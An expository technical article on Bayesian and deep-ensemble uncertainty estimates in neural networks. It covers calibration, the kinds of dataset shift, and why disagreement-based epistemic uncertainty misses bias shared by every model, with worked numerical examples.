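# Bayesian and ensemble uncertainty estimates under biased training data

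## How the two estimates are computed and how training data can be biased

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means giving each prediction a number that indicates how much to trust it. A classifier that reads chest X-rays might give pneumonia a probability of 95% or 55%, and a doctor would act differently in each case. Neural networks already output such probabilities, but these tend to be too high. For example, a network that assigns 95% probability to its answers may be right only 80% of the time.

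Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, attribute overconfident predictions to ordinary training, which produces one network when many others would fit the data about as well. That network gives confident predictions even where the others would disagree. Two families of methods combine predictions from more than one network. Bayesian methods average over a probability distribution on the network's weights, while deep ensembles train several networks from different random starts and average their predictions. Both depend on a single training set, which may differ systematically from the data encountered in deployment. This difference, called dataset bias, affects the uncertainty estimates as well as the predictions.

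### Averaging over a posterior

Write $w$ for the weights of a network, the (often millions of) numbers that training adjusts, and $p(y\mid x,w)$ for the probability that the network with those weights gives to label $y$ on input $x$. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior $p(w)$, usually a broad Gaussian centred on zero. Given a training set $D$ of pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

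$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(w)\,\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)}{\int p(w')\,\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w')\,dw'}$$

The product is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the training labels under weights $w$. Settings that fit the labels well gain probability at the expense of settings that fit them badly. The prediction for a new input is then the Bayesian model average, in which every setting counts in proportion to its posterior probability:

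$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Neither formula has a term for the deployment data. Both use the training pairs without adjustment, as if they were a representative sample.

Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that acts like a Gaussian prior, searches for the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The trained network then predicts as if the posterior had all its mass there, which is a limiting case of Bayesian prediction.

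Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of realistic size. Most practical methods replace it with an average over a modest number of weight settings,

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m),$$

and they differ in where $w_1,\dots,w_M$ come from.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior density and records its position at intervals, with an accept-or-reject step that corrects for errors in the simulation. Run for long enough, it yields samples from the true posterior, but this can take a great deal of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised chips to run HMC on a 20-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and the 720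 samples they kept took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Even then, the three separate runs matched well in their predictions but not in all of their weights. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, note that later work has questioned whether the runs explored the whole posterior. HMC is the best reference available for small networks, but it only approximates the exact answer.

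The cheaper methods all give up some fidelity:

- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts its parameters by gradient descent until it lies as close as possible to the posterior.
- The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the MAP solution and sets its width from the curvature of the log posterior at that point. For large networks people often apply it to the last layer only.
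- Monte Carlo dropout takes a network trained with dropout, the random switching-off of units, leaves the switching on at prediction time and averages several passes.
- SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, proposed, records the weights at intervals during the late stage of training, fits a Gaussian to them and samples from that.

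These four methods usually describe a single basin, a region of weight space around one good solution. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) argue that this makes variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout understate uncertainty, because networks in other basins may fit the data equally well but make different predictions. HMC is the more faithful method, but exact and approximate posteriors behave differently under shift, and the exact one does not always do better on unfamiliar inputs.

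### Deep ensembles and their two readings

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a recipe that needs almost no change to ordinary training:

1. Take a network that outputs a probability for each label, with a loss that is lowest on average when those probabilities match the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss qualifies.
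2. Draw $M$ sets of starting weights at random. Their default is $M=5$.
3. Train each network separately from its own start, on the whole training set, shuffling the examples at random. (An optional extra adds slightly perturbed copies of the inputs, chosen to raise the loss.)
4. For a new input, average the $M$ predicted distributions with equal weight.

Each member of a deep ensemble trains on the whole training set, starting from different random weights and seeing the examples in a different random order. Many older ensembles instead gave each member a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement and so contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made the results worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling produced enough variety. Because all members train on the same examples, none has a less biased sample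 than the others.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They argued that Bayesian averaging is a cautious way of selecting one model, because it assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and averages over many only because the data have not yet determined which. An ensemble combines models, and the combination may describe a process that no single member can. On this view, ensembles should do better under misspecification, when no setting of the weights describes the true process. They also warned that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to be robust when the domain shifts.

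Wilson and Izmailov dispute the contrast. Some ensembles do enlarge the set of available hypotheses, but a deep ensemble retrains the same architecture on the same data, so as data accumulate its members should converge just as the posterior does. They read it instead as a crude version of the Bayesian average, with samples placed at the bottoms of several basins. Jordahn and colleagues write the implied posterior as

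$$q(w)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta\big(w-w^{(m)}_{\text{MAP}}\big),$$

where $\delta$ stands for a point mass. The formula is an equal-weight mixture of MAP solutions, and putting it into the Bayesian model average gives back step 4 of the recipe. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) reaches the same form. In support, Wilson and Izmailov took a one-dimensional regression problem small enough for 200 HMC runs to give a near-exact answer. Fifty independently trained networks came close to that answer, including in the gaps between clusters of data, where variational inference was far too confident.

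The weak point of this reading is the equal weights. A posterior weights a basin by how much prior probability it contains and how well the settings in it fit the data. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) proved that an ensemble trained with an idealised form of gradient descent instead weights each local minimum by the share of random starts that lead to it. A poor minimum can therefore attract more members than a good one if more starts lead to it. They conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense. Yet when they built ensembles that do target a well-defined posterior, these did not consistently beat ordinary deep ensembles on eight regression datasets. Their explanation is that there are so many minima that a handful of networks end up in separate basins whatever the method,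 and then stay there.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by using the data to choose the prior. If the prior has all its mass on weight settings that attain the maximum likelihood, the likelihood is constant wherever the prior is positive, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. An ensemble of maximum-likelihood solutions, taken as the prior, is therefore also the exact posterior. The proof is short and correct, but it helps little with dataset bias, because a prior derived from the training set carries that set's faults and the Bayesian update leaves them in place. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such a prior may be too strong.

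Izmailov and colleagues compared predictions directly with those from HMC samples and found that deep ensembles came closer than standard variational inference, though they still differed clearly from HMC. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used the same HMC samples to test newer single-basin methods. These came closer than deep ensembles, and ensembles of them came closer still. A deep ensemble can therefore be read as a mixture that roughly approximates the posterior. It covers several basins but ignores the spread within each, its weights on the basins differ from the posterior's, and all its evidence comes from the same likelihood.

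### Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Posterior samples and ensemble members both supply a list of predicted distributions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ for each input, so the same summary applies to both. The usual one rests on entropy, $H[p]=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one. With $\bar p$ for the average of the $p_m$,

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\Big(H[\bar p]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H[p_m]\Big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

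Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, such as the toss of a fair coin, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the true relation between input and outcome. The epistemic term in the formula is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which is how much one would learn about the label, on average, from being told which model is right.

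If one model predicts $(0.9, 0.1)$ for two classes and another predicts $(0.1, 0.9)$, their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has an entropy of $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.325, so 0.325 of the total is aleatoric and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic. If both models instead predict $(0.5, 0.5)$, the total is still 0.693, but all of it is aleatoric because the models agree. Someone would have reason to collect more data in the first case but not in the second, although the averaged prediction is the same in both.

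If both models predict $(0.9, 0.1)$, the epistemic part is also zero. It stays zero even if the true answer is the other class, because an error that all the models share produces no disagreement between them.

The size of the epistemic term can also mislead when the models disagree. If two models predict $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$, they favour opposite classes, but the epistemic term is only 0.020 nats because each prediction is close to uniform. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known objection to the measure. They also report a more basic objection, that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a convention that depends on the model and its input features. A coin toss is random to a model whose only input is that a coin was tossed, but less random to one that receives the initial speed and spin. A further argument is therefore needed to show that the terms labelled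 "aleatoric" and "epistemic" track randomness and ignorance in the world.

For numerical outcomes, variances replace entropies. Each model outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Sort $N$ predictions into bins by their confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of predictions $n_b$ in it:

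$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions that fall into three bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Fraction correct | Correct minus confidence | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.010 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | −0.09 | −0.045 |

The ECE ignores the signs and comes to 0.070. Seligmann and colleagues propose keeping them, which gives the signed ECE, here −0.050. A negative value means the model is overconfident on the whole, and a positive value means it is underconfident. Gaps of opposite sign can cancel, as they partly do in the table, so a signed ECE near zero does not prove good calibration. In practice, Seligmann and colleagues found the two numbers nearly equal in absolute value, because most models err in the same direction on almost all their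 predictions.

ECE has two well-known faults. It changes with the choice of bins, and a useless model can score perfectly. If 70% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 70% chance has an ECE of zero but can't tell sick patients from healthy ones. People therefore usually also report a proper scoring rule, which is best on average only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. The log-likelihood is the average of $\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$ over the test examples, and higher is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the rest), and lower is better. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9 for the correct one has a log-likelihood of −0.105 and, in the version that divides by the number of classes, a Brier score of 0.01. If the 0.9 is on the wrong class, the scores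 are −2.303 and 0.81. A few confident mistakes can dominate the log-likelihood because it has no lower limit, whereas this version of the Brier score never exceeds 1.

All of these numbers are averages over a set of test examples, so they depend on where the examples come from. Researchers commonly split one dataset at random into training and test sets. The test set then has the same bias as the training set, and a model can be perfectly calibrated on it but badly calibrated in use. Training also depends on where its examples come from. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the best attainable predictions on training data are the true probabilities under the training distribution, which may not hold elsewhere.

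### Kinds of dataset bias

Let $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ be the joint distribution of inputs and labels that produced the training set, and $p_{\text{test}}(x,y)$ the one in deployment. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) defines dataset shift as $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq p_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. Dataset shifts can be usefully classified by which part of the joint distribution has changed.

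Under covariate shift the inputs change and the relation between input and label does not:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x)\neq p_{\text{test}}(x),\qquad p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$$

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Once the model is used in a phone app, people record their coughs with whatever microphone their phone has, and the recordings no longer resemble those in the training set. The relation the model learned still holds, but the training data provided little or no evidence for inputs like these.

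Selection is a more troublesome source of bias. Let $s(x,y)$ be the probability that a case with input $x$ and outcome $y$ gets into the training set. Then

$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=\frac{s(x,y)\,p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}s(x,y')\,p_{\text{test}}(y'\mid x)}$$

If $s$ depends on $x$ alone, it cancels, leaving only covariate shift. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which deals with data where only some cases have labels, relies on an assumption of this sort, called "selection on observables". If $s$ depends on the outcome, it does not cancel. Suppose a hospital's dataset includes every infected patient who comes in but only one in nine of the healthy ones, and 10% of patients with a particular set of symptoms are infected. Among patients in the dataset with those symptoms, the infected share is $0.1/(0.1+0.9/9)$, or 50%. A model that matches the dataset perfectly will overstate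 the risk for such patients fivefold.

When $s$ depends only on the outcome, as in the hospital, the result is prior-probability shift, or label shift, in which $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) also uses disease as its example, because infected people should look alike in training and test data even though the prevalence differs. Label shift is milder than the bias a lender faces when it sees repayment only for the applicants it approved. If the lender based those approvals partly on unrecorded impressions, selection depends on the outcome in a way that can't be determined from the records.

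Subpopulation shift concerns groups. If the population consists of groups $g$ in proportions $\pi(g)$, then

$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y)=\sum_g \pi_{\text{train}}(g)\,p(x,y\mid g),\qquad p_{\text{test}}(x,y)=\sum_g \pi_{\text{test}}(g)\,p(x,y\mid g)$$

and only the proportions differ. Imagine a skin-cancer classifier whose training photographs come 95% from light-skinned patients and 5% from dark-skinned ones, and a clinic where the split is even. Both groups were present in training, so nothing the clinic sees is strictly new, but the errors on the smaller group count for ten times as much as they did. Where the input reveals the group, as a photograph of skin largely does, this is a special case of covariate shift. Where it does not, the correct $p(y\mid x)$ changes as well, because the same input now comes from a different mix of people.

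A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training and not in deployment. Split the input into a part $c$ that bears on the label for lasting reasons and a part $a$ that does not, so that

$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid c)=p_{\text{test}}(y\mid c),\qquad p_{\text{train}}(y\mid a)\neq p_{\text{test}}(y\mid a)$$

Suppose most of the pneumonia cases in a set of chest X-rays come from one hospital, whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each image. A model can do well on this set by using the lungs, the mark, or both. At a hospital where the scanner marks every image, the mark carries no information and only the lungs are useful. If the lungs alone determine the diagnosis, the correct $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed, and this is also formally a covariate shift, because marked images of healthy lungs were rare and have become common. It deserves its own name because the training data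 don't determine which feature a model should use, and a wrong choice doesn't reduce accuracy until deployment.

Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. The inputs are then representative, $p_{\text{train}}(x)=p_{\text{test}}(x)$, but $p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\neq p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$. Suppose the radiologists who labelled a set of scans missed three in ten of the small tumours. Where the true chance of a small tumour is 90%, the labels would record one only 63% of the time, and more scans labelled by the same radiologists would only add evidence for the 63% figure. Concept shift is the broader term for any change in $p(y\mid x)$ with the inputs held fixed, even if nobody made a mistake. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* gives the example of a classifier that sorts news into "local" and "world". The articles can be the same everywhere, but the correct label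 depends on where the newspaper is.

Real datasets often combine several of these. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026), on pooling results from medical and other studies, uses a biased-sampling model that allows both covariate shift and prior-probability shift at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) observes that researchers favour these two assumptions partly because they are easy to compute with, and that critics have found them insufficient for common tasks. Some assumption is still necessary, because if the training and deployment distributions can differ in any way, the training data place no constraint on the labels in deployment.

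## Errors that every fitted model shares

Bayesian posteriors and ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty by how much their models' predictions differ, so this measure misses errors that all the models share. Biased training data can cause such errors by shifting all the predictions in the same direction. Averaging the predictions doesn't help because the average shifts too.

### Noise, bias and variance

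Suppose that $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat y$ be the prediction at $x$ of a model trained on a randomly drawn training set from a random start. Averaged over new outcomes, training sets and starts, the squared error is

$$E\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(f(x)-E[\hat y]\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{E\big[(\hat y-E[\hat y])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

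The bias-variance decomposition comes from writing the error as $\varepsilon+(f(x)-E[\hat y])+(E[\hat y]-\hat y)$, squaring it and averaging. The cross terms average to zero because the new noise is independent of the trained model and deviations from an average cancel out. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) gives a version for any proper scoring rule, so the argument also covers classifiers.

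The noise term is the aleatoric uncertainty. The variance is how much trained models differ from one another, and disagreement between models can estimate at least part of it. The bias is the difference between the average trained model's prediction and the truth. Disagreement can't be used to estimate the bias, because adding 5 to every model's prediction changes the bias by 5 without changing the disagreement.

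In a simple example, the truth is $y=x^2$ with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, and the model is a straight line. The least-squares slope is $\text{Cov}(x,x^2)/\text{Var}(x)=\tfrac{1}{12}/\tfrac{1}{12}=1$, and the line passes through the averages of $x$ and $y$, so the best line is $y=x-\tfrac16$. This looks like a decent fit on the training range, where the line is never off by more than 0.17 and its root-mean-square misfit of 0.075 is smaller than the noise. At $x=2$, however, it predicts 1.83, while the true value is 4.

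With 10,000 training points, the expected squared error at $x=2$ consists of 0.01 from noise, 4.69 from squared bias and 0.00005 from variance. A Bayesian who knows the noise level and starts from a broad prior gets a posterior standard deviation for the height of the line of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{10{,}000}\Big(1+12\,(2-\tfrac12)^2\Big)}\approx 0.005,$$

so the truth is about 400 posterior standard deviations away. An ensemble does no better. Squared error has a single minimum for a straight line, so fits that start from different places all reach the same line and show no disagreement at all. Refitting the line to resampled versions of the data produces a little, with a standard deviation of about 0.007.

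Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, argue that epistemic uncertainty should mean the whole gap between a predictor's expected loss and the best attainable, which for squared error is $(\hat y-f(x))^2$. On that definition, the epistemic uncertainty at $x=2$ is about 4.7, and the posterior variance of 0.00003 misses nearly all of it. (They train a second model to predict the error directly.)

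Dataset bias adds to the bias term. Let $f_{\text{test}}$ be the true relation in deployment, $f_{\text{train}}$ the relation in the distribution that produced the training set, and $h^*$ the best approximation to $f_{\text{train}}$ that the model can represent, again under the training distribution. Then

$$f_{\text{test}}-E[\hat y]=(f_{\text{test}}-f_{\text{train}})+(f_{\text{train}}-h^*)+(h^*-E[\hat y])$$

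Wrong labels or selection that depends on the outcome cause the first gap. The second gap is misspecification, which accounts for all of the straight line's error. The third comes from the training procedure, for example weight decay. A shortcut that every ensemble member learns is also a shared error.

### What the posterior concentrates on

More data of the same kind makes the straight line's posterior narrower without bringing it any closer to 4. To see why, compare the posterior probabilities of two parameter settings $w$ and $w'$. By Bayes' rule,

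$$\log\frac{p(w\mid D)}{p(w'\mid D)}=\log\frac{p(w)}{p(w')}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,w)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,w')}$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the data. The sum grows roughly in proportion to $n$, and its average per example approaches $K(w')-K(w)$, where

$$K(w)=E_{x\sim p_{\text{train}}}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x,w)\big)\Big]$$

and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the log ratio between the true probability and the model's. So the setting with the smallest $K$ eventually takes all the posterior probability, even if its $K$ is far from zero.

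For a line with known noise, $K$ is the average squared misfit divided by $2\times0.1^2$. A line through the same midpoint with slope 1.05 instead of 1 has an average squared misfit only 0.0002 larger on the training distribution. The posterior typically favours the better line by a factor of about 3 after 100 points and about $10^{45}$ after 10,000 points.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that if a smooth model has finitely many parameters and a unique setting closest to the training distribution, its posterior shrinks to the same point as maximum likelihood and approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate. They had already shown in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that the posterior of a model with infinitely many parameters also gathers near the closest points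 that the prior allows. This matters for neural networks because many settings of the weights can produce the same predictions on the training distribution, so the closest setting is rarely unique.

The expectation in $K$ runs over training inputs, so "closest" means closest where the training data lie. Suppose deployment inputs are uniform on $[1,2]$. The best line there is $y=3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$, with an average squared misfit of 0.006, while the line that the posterior settles on has 1.34. A good line for deployment was available in the model all along, and the posterior gives it practically no probability. (Importance weighting, which counts training examples more heavily if they resemble deployment inputs, changes what "closest" means but needs some overlap between the two ranges.)

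Kleijn and van der Vaart also showed that the posterior can have the wrong width even as a measure of uncertainty about the best-fitting setting. In their example, a model assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is $\sigma^2$. The Bayesian interval for the mean then has a half-width proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so its coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1. The straight line's posterior is slightly too narrow for the best-fitting line. Its standard deviation at $x=2$ is 0.0053, but the fitted value has a standard deviation of 0.0072 over repeated training sets. A 95% interval would contain the best line's value of 1.83 about 85% of the time and would practically never contain 4.

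One common repair is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which widens the posterior. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that people generally choose the power so that the posterior's spread matches the variation over repeated samples. For the straight line, this gives a standard deviation of 0.0072 instead of 0.0053. Putting the truth at $x=2$ within two standard deviations would require a power so small that the 10,000 points together counted as about a quarter of one point. Jewson adds that the effect of misspecification generally doesn't fade as data accumulate, unlike the influence of a badly chosen prior.

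McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, trace the collapse to the order of two operations. Among all distributions $Q$ over the parameters, the ordinary posterior minimises the first of these expressions, and the posterior they propose minimises the second:

$$-\int\frac1n\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,dQ(w)+\frac{\text{KL}(Q\|\text{prior})}{n}$$

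$$-\frac1n\sum_i\log\int p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,dQ(w)+\frac{\text{KL}(Q\|\text{prior})}{n}$$

The first expression averages the losses of individual models. As $n$ grows, the prior term vanishes, so the expression is minimised by putting all the weight on the model with the lowest loss. The second uses the loss of the averaged prediction, which can favour a mixture when no single model is right. In one of the paper's simulations, a regression coefficient switches at random between 2 and −2. Standard posteriors settle on a single value, while the posterior based on the second expression recovers the mixture.

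The same distinction weakens Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' argument for deep ensembles under misspecification. Each member of an ordinary deep ensemble minimises its own loss, so any differences between members are accidental rather than chosen to improve the combined prediction, and in the straight-line case the members don't differ at all.

A posterior that keeps its spread under misspecification can also help detect misspecification when compared with the ordinary posterior. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) makes this comparison for seismic velocities reconstructed from sensor readings. The ordinary and predictive posteriors were almost identical when the model had the sensors in the right places. They clearly differed when it had them in the wrong places, where the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors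 but wider than the predictive one in the central region. The comparison can only detect misfit that the training data reveal. For the straight line, that misfit averages 0.075 and does not determine the error of 2.17 at $x=2$.

### Variation from the data and from the training procedure

Even the variance term has parts that a given method may miss. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, separate data variability, which arises because another training set would have given another model, from procedural variability, which comes from the starting weights and the order of the examples and would remain even with infinite data. With $D$ for the training set and $\gamma$ for the random choices in training,

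$$\text{Var}(\hat y)=\underbrace{E_D\big[\text{Var}_\gamma(\hat y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{procedural}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(E_\gamma[\hat y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{data}}$$

The members of a deep ensemble share one training set $D$ and differ in $\gamma$, so their disagreement can estimate only the procedural part. That part is zero for the straight line.

Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a synthetic problem with a known true function, $y=\sin\!\big(1/(5(x+0.16)^3)\big)$ plus noise of standard deviation $x^2$. The function oscillates quickly on the left, where there is hardly any noise, and is simple on the right, where the noise is large. A good method should therefore report mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right. To measure how much trained networks vary, they drew 20 training sets and trained 10 networks from different initializations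 on each. They call these 200 networks the reference distribution, and they compared it with a ten-member deep ensemble and several other methods, each trained on only one training set.

On the left the ensemble got the split the wrong way round. Its average prediction missed the true curve, the members agreed with one another, and the error appeared in the noise estimate. The reason is that each network also outputs a variance, and the likelihood is highest when that variance equals the average squared distance between data and prediction:

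$$E\big[\hat\sigma^2(x)\big]=\sigma^2(x)+\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2$$

The noise estimate thus includes systematic error. If a constant noise level were fitted along with the straight line, the estimate would be 0.125 instead of 0.1. Someone who took the output at face value would conclude that neither more data nor a better model could help on the left, although both would.

The ensemble's disagreement was also smaller than the variance of the reference distribution. When Jiménez and colleagues removed the data part from the reference, the two came much closer, as one would expect if random starts are all that the ensemble measures. The averages over the test inputs were as follows:

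| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 training points | Epistemic variance, 500 training points | Average error of the mean, 500 training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
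| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.115 |
| HMC | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.129 |

The last column is in the units of $y$, but the variances are in squared units, so their square roots are needed for comparison. For the ensemble with 500 points, the typical disagreement is about 0.06, while the average error is 0.10. The bootstrap ensemble still fell well short of the reference, even though it varies the data.

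The results for Bayesian methods are harder to interpret. Jiménez and colleagues write that the estimates of every method fall below the reference, but their own averages put HMC and the Laplace approximation about 30 to 100 times above it. They call the Bayesian estimates more careful and realistic in one place, but attribute them to a failure to learn the function in another. The second explanation seems more plausible, because with 100 points HMC's estimate of the noise was off by 7.9 on average, compared with 0.24 for the deep ensemble. Their HMC runs were also far smaller than the one Izmailov and colleagues needed for a small image classifier, and they ran the Laplace approximation with a noise setting of 2, although the true noise never exceeds 1. These figures are therefore weak evidence about the estimates an exact posterior would give, but they do show that a large epistemic estimate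 can be as uninformative as a small one.

Jiménez and colleagues repeated the exercise on records of New York taxi trips, with log trip duration as the outcome. They split 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The variance of the predictions averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on a hundredth of the data gave an estimate of 0.0083. It captured most of the procedural variance and about two thirds of the total, a much smaller shortfall than on the synthetic problem. HMC's estimate was 0.115, about nine times the total.

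Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found much the same division. They made reweighted copies of a training set, trained an ensemble of classifiers on each, and split the epistemic uncertainty into a part from reweighting and a part from random seeds. The reweighting part was 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10 photographs, 30% on the larger image collection ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on a set of only 900 skin lesion images. An ordinary deep ensemble's estimate closely tracked the seed part on all four datasets. Jain and Bates drew a more favourable conclusion from the division, that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger share of epistemic uncertainty.

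The two papers largely agree on what ensembles measure but differ on what counts as the total. Jain and Bates assume a well-specified model, in which the bias eventually disappears. They prove that epistemic uncertainty then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Under the same assumption, 90% of that uncertainty is a good share to capture. They acknowledge that the assumption is tenuous for deep networks. If some bias doesn't shrink, an ensemble could capture all of the variance and still miss most of the error.

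Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, to check for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, and to use several methods side by side. The lower-bound reading is sensible for ensembles, though HMC and the Laplace approximation violated it as a bound on the variance in their own experiments. It is also weak advice, since 0.005 is a valid lower bound on an error of 2.17. Held-out data help only if they come from deployment. Testing on a random tenth of the training set would reveal that the line is off by about 0.075 on inputs between 0 and 1, but not how far off it is at $x=2$.

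### The objection that neural networks are flexible enough

Misspecification can affect flexible models as well as simple ones. This is true even though a sufficiently large neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including curves that a straight line would fit poorly.

This is partly right, because the straight line in the example is unfairly rigid. Adding an $x^2$ term makes the model well-specified, and with a broad prior the posterior at $x=2$ then lies close to 4 with a standard deviation of 0.03, six times that of the straight line. The standard deviation rises to 0.17 for a cubic, 0.98 for a fourth-degree polynomial and 5.7 for a fifth-degree one. All of these curves are nearly indistinguishable between 0 and 1, so the data can't determine how they continue to 2. A flexible model's posterior can reflect this uncertainty, while the straight line's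 could not.

Jiménez and colleagues accept that flexible networks have little approximation error, but reply that training on limited data requires regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its data as closely as it could, such as weight decay or early stopping. Regularisation lowers the variance and raises the bias. The quadratic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the model is $a+bu+cu^2$ with $u=x-\tfrac12$, so that the truth has $b=c=1$, and a penalty of $0.01\,(b^2+c^2)$ is added to the average squared error. As the number of points grows, the fit approaches $b=0.89$ and $c=0.36$, and its prediction at $x=2$ approaches 2.45 instead of 4. Fits from different starting points all give the same prediction, even though the model can represent the truth exactly. With this much data, tuning the penalty on a validation set would weaken it, and a fixed Bayesian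 prior would lose its influence without any tuning. Neither remedy is available where data are scarce, and a large network often has little data about the inputs that matter.

Lahlou and colleagues add that the prior and limited compute restrict which functions training can reach in practice, and that stochastic gradient descent favours some solutions over others in ways that nobody fully understands. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, point out that the approximation theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and that the network may need exponentially many units. The form of the output can also restrict a flexible network. In their example, a car approaches a fork in the road, and the best prediction for a network that outputs a Gaussian is the average of left and right, which is straight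 ahead between the lanes. All members of an ensemble with the same kind of output would make the same prediction.

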